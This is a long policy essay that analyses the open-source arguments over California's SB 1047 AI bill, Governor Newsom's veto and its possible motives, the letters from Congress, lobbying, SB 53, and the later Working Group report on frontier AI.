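Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, wrote that the shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener quoted that line in order to reject it in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July. (The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calls itself a16z.)

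Wiener had taken the same position since the spring. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, he wrote that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had open-sourced a model, which made it "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers". But the bill's definition then still covered every computer in the possession of "a person", so the critics read the text more accurately than Wiener, who was describing what he intended.

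By 1 July the committee's amendments had brought the text close to his description. He wrote that he believed the bill had never required developers to shut down versions outside their control, and that the amendments now made this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that it was not clear at all. The firm's chief legal officer noted that the definition mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives, so the duty to shut down covered models themselves had no such limit. This was a fair reading of a carelessly worded definition, although the flaw mattered little in practice. Three weeks later the drafters added the missing limit, and the change matches the objection closely enough to suggest that the firm's letter, or someone else making the same point, prompted it.

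The firm's other complaints about shutdown were weaker. It argued that developers could not know before training whether the bill would cover a model, so they would have to build a kill switch into every model. But coverage depended on computation and cost, which developers can estimate in advance. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That risk would be serious if the switch were inside the model, but the committee had already rewritten the definition to let developers put it in the hardware.

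Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, worried more about people who build on open models than about those who release them. In her Fortune essay *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (6 August 2024), she wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs that might "be deleted". She predicted that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community".

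By then the bill had excluded downloaded copies from the shutdown duty for almost seven weeks, but Li did not mention the change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had answered this fear in June, writing that the bill required shutdown only for models that developers "themselves control". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point in an open letter to Li. He also complained that she had offered no alternative for addressing mass-casualty risks.

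Li's worry was valid for closed models. Andreessen Horowitz noted that a startup relying on a covered model could suddenly lose access if the Attorney General got a court to order a shutdown. This could happen to a startup that used the model through the developer's service, but one that had downloaded the weights could keep running them.

Li had a commercial interest in AI that her essay did not disclose. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers and that Fortune had not mentioned the company alongside her essay. That interest is a reason to check her claims carefully, but her claim about deletion is wrong because of what the bill said, not because of who funded her company.

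By late August some opponents were no longer focused on the full shutdown requirement. Ben Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over eight million times in a month and that no developer could recall those files. But he attributed the full shutdown requirement to "earlier drafts" and spent most of his essay on other provisions.

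### Prison for a wrong prediction

Y Combinator's letter, which about 140 startups signed, also warned that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). The warning referred to a rule that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener called the claim a scare tactic, and he was right that a mistaken forecast isn't perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement under oath.

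Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made a better argument about the same rule. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to readers written after the June amendments, Ng observed that a developer would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms its model might cause, although leading researchers did not know what those harms were. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. Both thought large companies could absorb the legal costs more easily than open-source projects, many of which have no revenue.

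Wiener dropped the perjury penalty in August. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a fierce attack on SB 1047 published by From the New World, conceded that the bill had "genuinely improved", above all on criminal liability. The perjury penalty had also worried closed developers, so its removal is poor evidence of open-source influence in particular.

### Small companies, universities and the models they use

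Li wrote that SB 1047 would harm public research, universities and "little tech" (small technology companies). After the bill passed, academics sent Newsom an *Open Letter* asking for a veto, arguing that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small business. It had 228 signatories, headed by the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez.

Supporters replied that hardly any of these people would have to comply, because the bill's thresholds were so high. In May, Wiener wrote that it would impose no requirements on "garage startups or teenagers tinkering with open model weights at home". Marcus thought that companies able to spend $100 million on one training run were "not exactly 'little-tech'". Li herself accepted that academic models fell below the threshold. She feared that better public funding would one day push them above it, but a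 university that could spend $100 million on a model could probably afford to test it.

Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, raised the same issue but was more sympathetic to the bill. He told Fortune (2024) in July that its aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with his company's positions. But he objected that the drafters were thinking of large companies with products, when public or philanthropic organizations might also train covered models. Hugging Face had its own stake in the outcome because its business is hosting open models.

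Andreessen Horowitz disputed that startups would be unaffected. It wrote that even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, which doesn't show that they spent that much on one model.

The firm also misread the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations when it counted three existing models above it: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The threshold applied to further training of a model that was already covered, whereas those three had used that much computation for their original training. It was also untrue that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The summer text placed its duties on developers, defined as anyone who had either trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold.

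The firm was right on one point that Wiener's July letter got slightly wrong. The letter repeatedly said that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train, but the text at the time set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener closed this gap in August by adding a $10 million minimum. The fixed minimum also addressed Ng's worry that an unelected board could lower the fine-tuning threshold until it covered small teams.

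None of this addressed the stronger form of the academic argument. Most universities download frontier models rather than train them. Li asked how computer science departments would teach students if there were no open-weight models to study. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (International Center for Law & Economics, June 2024) called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and said that researchers who study models' inner workings and safety would lose material they need.

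A professor whose work fell below SB 1047's thresholds would have had no duties under the bill, but could still have lost access to new models if Meta stopped publishing them. The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but this would have provided computing power, not the weights of a $100 million model. Whether the bill would have hurt academics therefore depended on whether it would have discouraged large companies from releasing weights.

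### Favouring closed companies and driving work elsewhere

Andreessen Horowitz titled one section of its letter "SB 1047 privileges closed-source models over their open-source counterparts". The firm disclosed that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones.

The firm's main evidence was the bill's advisory committee on open-source AI, which Wiener had presented as a benefit. The firm argued that the committee could only add burdens, because every covered developer already had to meet the bill's minimum requirements and a court might treat the committee's guidelines as a measure of what was reasonable. The concern about courts was sensible in general but applied poorly to this committee. Its evaluation guidelines were for open-source models that could not cause critical harm, and developers of those models had little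 to fear from the bill.

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI and helped develop the fine-tuning methods behind modern language models, had a simpler reason to expect closed companies to gain an advantage. Howard (2024) argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that restrictions on release would do little harm to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which seldom released the weights of their best models, but would hurt their open competitors. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, similarly predicted in its September statement that startups would lose access to advanced models and rely more on proprietary systems.

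Most of the closed companies that SB 1047 supposedly favored did not want it. Google told legislators that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic gave it measured support after suggesting amendments. This makes it hard to believe the accusation that big companies were behind the bill. It doesn't refute Howard, though, because a company can dislike a law that costs it money even if the law costs its rivals more.

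Meta had a stake both as a large company and as a publisher of open weights. It wrote in its letter that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", an objection any technology company could have made. Lovely (2024), writing in The Nation, quoted Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, asking more bluntly whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reported that LeCun rebuked the bill's supporters a day after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, endorsed it.

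Opponents also disagreed with each other about open models. Developers who build on open weights wanted modified versions of existing models to be exempt. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee in June that the bill was too lenient on these derivatives. It thought exempting them would entrench the biggest models at the expense of new ones.

The claim that companies would leave California depended partly on whether the bill would cover developers based elsewhere. Y Combinator wrote that companies elsewhere "will be free from this burden". Wiener answered that the law would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, as California's privacy law did. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such condition, and the summer draft's definition of a developer mentioned neither location nor business in California.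 The firm concluded that courts would confine the law to the state's borders, so developers could escape it by moving. Wiener's reading was at least as plausible as the firm's for a company selling a service to Californians, but it is less certain for one that posts free model weights on a global website.

Neither side had much evidence about whether companies would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta were holding back AI products from the European Union because of its rules, but withholding products from customers is different from moving laboratories. The firm also cited tech job losses in San Francisco and San Jose in 2022 and 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Wiener replied that people had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, and that it had not happened.

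Howard and Andreessen Horowitz also feared that China would gain. In June 2024 Howard judged Alibaba's Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 generally stronger than Llama 3, then the leading American open model. He expected limits on Californian releases to leave Americans dependent on Chinese models. The risk was real, but by Howard's own account Chinese models had already taken the lead without SB 1047.

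### Regulating uses instead of models

Many opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Howard wrote to legislators on 29 April that they should regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, not model development.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter he wrote after the Senate vote in May, Ng explained the idea using the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if lawmakers made the manufacturer liable for every harmful use, it would shut down or make only feeble motors, and people would lose useful products as well as harmful ones. He concluded that safety was a property of applications and that nobody could judge it by examining the motor.

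In his June essay, Howard turned this into a drafting proposal. He distinguished between releasing a model (giving others its weights and code) and deploying it (running it in a system that affects the world). In his view, weights do nothing on their own. He proposed replacing "model" with "system" throughout SB 1047 and applying the safety duties only to deployment, including deployment inside the company that trained the model. A developer could then publish weights freely, and whoever built a product with them would have to make it safe.

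Howard thought the bill had already moved partway toward regulating systems rather than models. It defined an AI model as a system whose outputs could influence physical or virtual environments, and he doubted that this described a raw language model, which only predicts the next word. After publication, he added a note saying the Assembly committee had told him the definition was meant for systems. Legislators still kept the duties on models, and no later amendment adopted his distinction.

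Howard's proposal works well for ordinary products. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans is easy to find and can be made to test it. The proposal works much less well against the attackers SB 1047 was meant to stop. Somebody planning a biological attack with a downloaded model would count as the deployer, and would not file a safety assessment. Howard acknowledged that another developer could always remove safeguards from open software, and that a law of this kind could only define what was illegal. Andreessen Horowitz observed that federal law already prohibited biological weapons, weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. Supporters of the bill wanted to prevent such attacks, so criminal penalties afterwards gave them little reassurance.

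Li and Ng also complained that SB 1047 ignored harms people were already suffering, such as deepfakes. On 11 August, Wiener answered a similar complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the legislature usually handles such problems one bill at a time. It had begun the session with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration, including bills on pornographic deepfakes and on identifying AI-generated content. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

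Some opponents objected less to disclosure. Howard's April letter recommended encouraging transparency rather than requiring it. Brooks contrasted SB 1047 with the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which required developers to make disclosures but did not control what their models could do or how they distributed them. An open-source company had thus treated disclosure as the more tolerable kind of rule a year before California enacted SB 53.

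### Answering for what strangers do with a copy

The longest-lasting objection was that developers should not be held responsible for modifications they could neither foresee nor prevent. Li wrote in August that SB 1047 would hold a model's original developer liable along with the person who misused it, and that no developer could "predict every possible use". Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce had already made much the same argument. Ng added that nobody knew how to prevent people from fine-tuning an open model to remove its refusals.

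Howard gave an example of how little training that takes. Alibaba had trained Qwen 2 to give the Chinese government's positions, and it answered that Taiwan had "never been a country". A group of developers then fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of its original training time and released the result as Dolphin, which called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of a million or more Uyghurs. The draft of SB 1047 at the time held the original developer responsible unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computation, over 800 times Dolphin's share.

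From this Howard inferred that no developer could ever show an open model to be safe, so a law requiring such proof would stop all releases above the threshold. His example does not support so broad a conclusion. Dolphin shows that cheap fine-tuning can change what a model will say, but not that it can teach pathogen design to a model that lacks the knowledge to begin with. A developer can test for that before release, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. Even the June text did not require proof of safety, but prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

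Several claims about liability were also too broad. The bill did not make developers liable for every misuse, although Ng's motor analogy implied that it did. Marcus reminded Li that it covered only specified catastrophes and required reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. Wiener wrote that he had rejected automatic liability for damage, a licensing requirement and a right for the public to sue.

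Wiener's best argument was that developers could already be held liable under California's Civil Code, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Even without SB 1047, a victim could sue the developer of a model of any size. He claimed that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" because only the Attorney General could sue under it, and only if a developer had skipped its safety work and a catastrophe had followed.

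That description understated the bill, which would also have let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe, according to the Assembly committee's summary. The committee also noted that the bill's duties added to those in existing law. A developer would have faced a new kind of lawsuit in addition to the existing ones, and new duties to write safety protocols, run tests and undergo audits.

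Andreessen Horowitz argued that developers' liability under existing law was smaller than Wiener claimed. Most software comes with a contract between developer and user, and California's courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses where a contract governs. The argument is sound for a business whose software fails, but weak for victims of a biological attack, who have suffered physical injury and never signed a contract. The gap between existing law and the bill mattered most for large cyberattacks, where much of the damage might be financial. The enrolled bill widened that gap by voiding contract terms that waived a developer's liability.

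The August amendments eased the problem, but developers still had to consider what others might do with modified copies. From the New World wrote that the main problem remained because the bill still punished AI research instead of bad actors. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley said the changes had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be "a significant burden".

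Brooks gave the fullest account of what he thought had survived, and he was right about some of it. His first example was the duty to protect models against misuse and modification, but the final text limited this to copies the developer controlled. His second was the duty to make a model's actions traceable, which he compared to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers print. This duty did cover downloaded copies, but only as far as was reasonably possible, which is not very far for an open-weight model. He also said developers had to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, when the bill required reasonable care.

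His remaining complaint, the most serious, was that nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for an open release, and that a developer would find out only from a jury's verdict. Ng had similarly argued earlier in the summer that a company might take precautions everyone thought sensible, and a jury might judge them years later by standards that had since changed. Wiener answered that federal guidance and industry practice would fill in the details, and that the bill was clearer than the general duty of care it built on. He may have been right about closed models, but there was little settled practice for open ones, and the Assembly committee had shared the doubts about fine-tuning.

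Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same technical facts. If nobody can recall or repair a model after release, they reasoned, its developer should have to examine it more carefully beforehand, just as a company releasing an organism into the wild should be more careful than one keeping it in a laboratory. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, accepted that open models had benefits but warned that they could do irreversible harm. According to Kohler, he argued that a developer could not deal with this by listing "illegal activity" in its terms of service. Bengio (2024), writing in Fortune nine days after Li, called SB 1047 a "positive and reasonable step" for both safety and innovation.

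Howard replied that more thorough testing would not help. Wiener had written that a developer who found a dangerous capability must install reasonable safeguards, but safeguards are part of the system built around a model, and anyone can remove them once the model is published. If tests showed that a cheaply modified version could help someone build a weapon, the developer's only safe course would be to keep the weights private. Supporters could accept that result and expected it to be rare. Wiener acknowledged that frontier models might never develop such capabilities, in which case developers would have to do little beyond testing. Opponents expected companies to be cautious well beyond the dangerous cases, because a company that gains little from giving a model away will not risk a lawsuit over it.

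Neither side had evidence about how often this would happen, since no developer had yet faced such a law. But they disagreed less about the worst cases than their language suggested. Brooks wrote that the bill's obligations "might not be so alarming" if they covered only catastrophes such as weapons of mass destruction. He objected to the $500 million category, which he thought could cover any useful technology, including messaging apps that criminals use for fraud. The bill was narrower than that, because its financial threshold applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to serious crimes that a model committed autonomously. But it also had a catch-all for other harms of comparable gravity, and a cautious lawyer advising an open-weight developer would have worried about how broadly it could be read.

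## Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto SB 1047, or it would become law without his signature (Lazzaro, 2024, *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge*). He vetoed it on 29 September. His official explanation, the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), is about three pages long and does not mention open-source models. Yet twelve days before the veto, he had told an audience in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's effect on the open-source community.

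### The arguments in the veto message

Newsom began with the threshold, writing that the main question was whether to regulate models according to their cost and computation or according to "the system's actual risks". In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi agreed that this was the key question but favored cost and computation, arguing that the most capable future models are the ones that could cause a catastrophe. Somebody has to measure actual risks before a law can act on them, so a law based on those risks still needs a rule for deciding whose models to test, and Newsom did not propose one.

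Newsom also argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that regulating only the largest could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The premise is plausible, since a model trained only on biological data might be hazardous even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. But the argument is an odd reason to reject the bill, because it implies that SB 1047 covered too few models. Extending the bill to smaller models would have been far worse for open-weight developers, whose existing models all fell below the threshold.

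Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was right that the duties depended on the model, not its use, but the developer of a harmless large model would have had little to do beyond tests, paperwork and audits. Of the objections in his veto message, this one comes closest to what open-source advocates wanted, since Howard and Ng had both argued for regulating applications. Trade groups with no particular interest in open weights had also asked legislators to target misuse instead of model development.

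Finally, Newsom refused to accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how quickly AI is improving and in what directions. He noted that the US AI Safety Institute was already writing guidance on national security risks, and that state agencies were studying threats to California's infrastructure under an order he had issued in 2023.

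It is hard to know what evidence would have satisfied Newsom. No AI model had caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill described, so the evidence would have had to come largely from tests of the most advanced models, which SB 1047 would have required. But testing methods were immature, and the bill would have held developers responsible for testing properly before anyone had agreed on how to do that.

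Newsom also thought the framework was too rigid, and said that any framework must keep pace with the technology. Some opponents thought the threshold was too easy to change, because the final bill let a state agency revise the definition of a covered model. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight business and policy groups complained that the agency would have to calculate average prices for cloud computing, although cloud companies often negotiate prices customer by customer. The groups feared that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim".

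### What Newsom conceded and what he left out

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also disagreed that the state had no role in national security risks. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. So he had no objection in principle to a state law on catastrophic risk, and he signed one a year later.

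Newsom's veto message does not mention open-source or open-weight models, full shutdown or derivatives. That omission is weak evidence of what he thought about them, because he also left out liability, audits and whistleblowers. He discussed the thresholds and mentioned the Board of Frontier Models, but said almost nothing about how the rest of the bill worked.

A veto message is good evidence of the reasons a governor is willing to defend in public, but it can't prove that those reasons moved him or that others did not. A governor who vetoed a bill to please donors would be unlikely to say so. If Newsom was worried about open models, he might also have left that out, because Wiener could have replied that the shutdown requirement no longer covered downloaded copies.

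### Newsom's remarks in September

Newsom's remarks at a conference held by the software company Salesforce on 17 September are the best direct evidence that open-source objections reached him. He said that sensible regulation was hard to achieve with SB 1047 because of the bill's outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). The academics' *Open Letter* asking for a veto had made the same argument, pairing damage to open-source AI with a "chilling effect", but the phrase is too common to show that Newsom had read the letter.

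He mentioned it in only one clause, though, and kept returning to California's lead in AI. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". He also suggested that people had probably overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight, and he worried more about the effect of signing several wrong bills over a few years. TechCrunch thought he might have been tailoring his remarks to an audience of technology workers.

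Newsom talked as if he had not yet decided. In an interview at the same conference, he described standing backstage at an AI event while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that, days before the veto, he said that with a bill like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, private conversations may have influenced him more than published letters did.

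### The letters from Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, set out the open-source case in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. She also shared Li's fear of kill switches, writing that they would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models. Her concern about liability was serious, but the one about kill switches, like Li's, was out of date for downloaded models.

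On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quoted their view that it was unreasonable "to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products". They added that developers could hardly certify outcomes without intruding on users' privacy. This argument is strongest for open-weight models. The members also objected more broadly that safety testing was in its infancy, that the bill neglected present harms such as deepfakes, and that it put California's economy at risk for little benefit.

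An Assembly committee adopted Wiener's August amendments the same day. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, with a copy to Newsom, praising the changes but still opposing the bill. They repeated a warning from the 15 August letter that the bill would encourage developers to keep highly capable models closed. They also argued that if California restricted the release of dangerous derivatives, somebody in another state would publish them and Californians would download them. That argument is good for modified versions, which almost anyone can make and post, but weaker for the original models, because only a few large companies could train those and nearly all of them do business in California.

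Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also issued a statement against the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from Encode Justice, the youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, Gandhi wrote that Pelosi's statement repeated many of the points in the letter to Newsom. On open models, Gandhi pointed to the narrowed shutdown duty and the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, but neither provision addressed the concern about cheaper modifications.

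Pelosi may have had other reasons to oppose Wiener's bill. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress, and so did her daughter. Many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken him, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report. Less than an hour after Newsom announced the veto, Pelosi praised him and wrote that "AI springs from California".

In her first letter, Lofgren supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words in his veto message to describe the AI Safety Institute's work. The match is unlikely to be chance, so somebody in his office had probably read the letter or something that borrowed from it. Lofgren and Newsom both also called the field, or the science behind it, "still in its infancy", but that phrase is a cliché. If the office had read the letter itself,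 it also had a full paragraph on open-source models to draw on, but Newsom used the argument about evidence instead. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted California to defer to Congress, which Newsom declined to do.

### Lobbying by companies and investors

Interest groups spent nearly $168 million lobbying California's government between July and September 2024, a record for one quarter, according to CalMatters (2024). That total is weak evidence that lobbying led to the veto, because most of the money had nothing to do with AI and companies do not have to report how much they spend on each bill.

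Google spent the most, at $10.7 million. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* traced $9.75 million of that to two associations that advertised against bills requiring technology companies to pay for news. That leaves about $1 million for all of Google's other lobbying, and the company listed more than 30 bills. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its lobbying in the same quarter. According to the Los Angeles Times, the two companies together had spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of the year on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Wiener himself said that Google's effort against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" inside the Capitol, and that much of it took place online.

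Personal access may have mattered more than money. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception* that the firm also urged voters to lobby against the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticize it. Neither account shows which arguments Kinney made to the governor. The firm had argued publicly and at length about open models, but Kinney might well have talked to Newsom about jobs and tax revenue.

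The investor Ron Conway is another example. Like several other technology executives and investors, he gave more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. He reportedly fought hard against SB 1047. Transformer noted that he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, but those companies had such different interests in the bill that his investments do not show which objection mattered most to him.

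### Weighing the rival explanations

Newsom's September remark and the letters from Congress support the view that open-source concerns contributed to the veto. So does his choice of Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked the bill partly for its effect on open-source developers, to help lead the expert group he announced with the veto. Opponents also claimed credit for the veto. *A victory for innovation and open source*, a letter from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, credited Yann LeCun and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, among others. This is weaker evidence, because campaigners usually believe that their campaign worked. Newsom's own explanation did not mention open source, so the letter quoted his passages about evidence instead.

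Pressure from the wider industry explains more of what Newsom said and did. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, doubted that he would ever sign a bill that faced so much organized local opposition from the industry behind the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. *Governor Newsom vetoes sweeping AI regulation SB 1047*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reported that observers thought lobbying by technology and venture capital firms was a key factor, along with the opposition from Congress. Still, Newsom did not always do what the industry wanted. In the same session he signed 17 bills on AI and a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which two technology trade groups opposed.

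Industry pressure and open-source concerns are also hard to separate because business groups adopted the open-source argument. The notes to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cite its own comments to NTIA on open models, alongside Lofgren's letter. A governor reluctant to say he was protecting large companies could talk about open-source programmers instead, but Newsom may also have been persuaded that open models helped keep California's industry competitive.

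Some observers thought Newsom was preparing to run for president. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* quotes Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, as saying that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for a future candidate. This is informed speculation from the losing side, and some electoral incentives favored signing the bill. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported it, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a group of Hollywood celebrities also wanted Newsom to sign it. Ambition explains the veto only if he cared more about donors than about those voters. His spokesman rejected the idea that he had to be either a friend or an enemy of the technology industry.

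Of these concerns, Newsom's worry about California's economic lead in AI has the strongest evidence. He raised it repeatedly in September and opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. He probably thought he was protecting open-source developers, among others.

### Does SB 53 fit the stated reason?

The remaining explanation is that Newsom meant what he wrote about thresholds. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, is a test of that explanation because it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

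The case against Newsom is that his objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. A small specialized model that could help someone build a biological weapon falls outside both bills. The thresholds apply regardless of whether a model is used in a hospital or to write poems. The revenue test is even further from "actual risks" because it measures the size of the company, not anything about the model. If regulating only the largest models gives the public a false sense of security, SB 53 should do so too.

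Newsom's defenders could answer that the right threshold depends on the consequences of crossing it. Under SB 1047, crossing it would have meant a duty of reasonable care, possible lawsuits and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so covering the wrong models would have done real harm. Under SB 53, it mostly means publishing information, so a crude threshold burdens developers less and may produce the evidence that Newsom had found lacking. He also sought and received expert advice between vetoing SB 1047 and signing SB 53. He wrote that SB 1047 relied too heavily on size, but never that a law must not use computation as a threshold.

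The defence is reasonable, but it gives a different reason from the one Newsom stated. His veto message criticized at length the bill's choice of which models to regulate, and said little about liability or the ban on unsafe releases. If the same choice became acceptable once those duties were gone, they were probably a larger part of his objection than he admitted. Open-weight developers had particular reason to fear the duties, but Google and OpenAI also wanted them removed.

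## What the Working Group recommended, and what it said about open models

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to advise California on the most capable AI models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes their task as an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of these models. Newsom's veto message had criticized SB 1047 for lacking almost exactly this kind of analysis.

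Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 less than eight weeks before the veto, partly because she expected it to devastate open-source developers. The group set out its plans that December in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), which introduced her as co-director of a Stanford institute and did not mention her opposition to the bill.

### Who wrote the report

The Working Group published its conclusions in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report named 23 people, nearly all from the three leaders' institutions. The group wrote that it was not arguing for or against any particular bill.

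Other critics of SB 1047 besides Li were involved. The Berkeley professors Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica had headed the academics' letter asking Newsom for a veto. Gonzalez was one of the group's five senior advisors, and Stoica reviewed the draft. But Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly supported the bill, also reviewed the draft, and the group took most of its summary of AI's abilities and dangers from an international scientific report he led. Another senior advisor, Dawn Song, had written a paper with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on managing extreme risks from AI.

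### How the group reached its conclusions

AI had caused no catastrophe to study, so the group looked to history. Its main cases were the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful, even though their own research had confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming accurately, but the company called such projections speculative. The group concluded that companies often know the most about their products' dangers, and that outsiders need some way to check their claims. It used shorter examples, such as seat belts and building codes, to support its view that safety rules need not cripple an industry.

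These cases favour disclosure partly because of how the group chose them. In two of the three, companies hid what they knew. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the liability parts of the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, took a different lesson from climate change. They argued that the science has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this hasn't been nearly enough to change what fossil fuel companies do. They wanted companies to pay for the harm they cause.

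The internet case comes closest to the problem of open weights. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The group used this case to show that early design choices are hard to undo. The group did not compare the worm with a downloadable model, which a developer also can't recall after release.

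The group relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index for evidence about AI companies themselves. The index scored 14 developers on how much they made public. Average disclosure scores were 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for efforts to reduce risks and 15 percent for how people used their models. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, and Percy Liang, a senior advisor, helped create the index.

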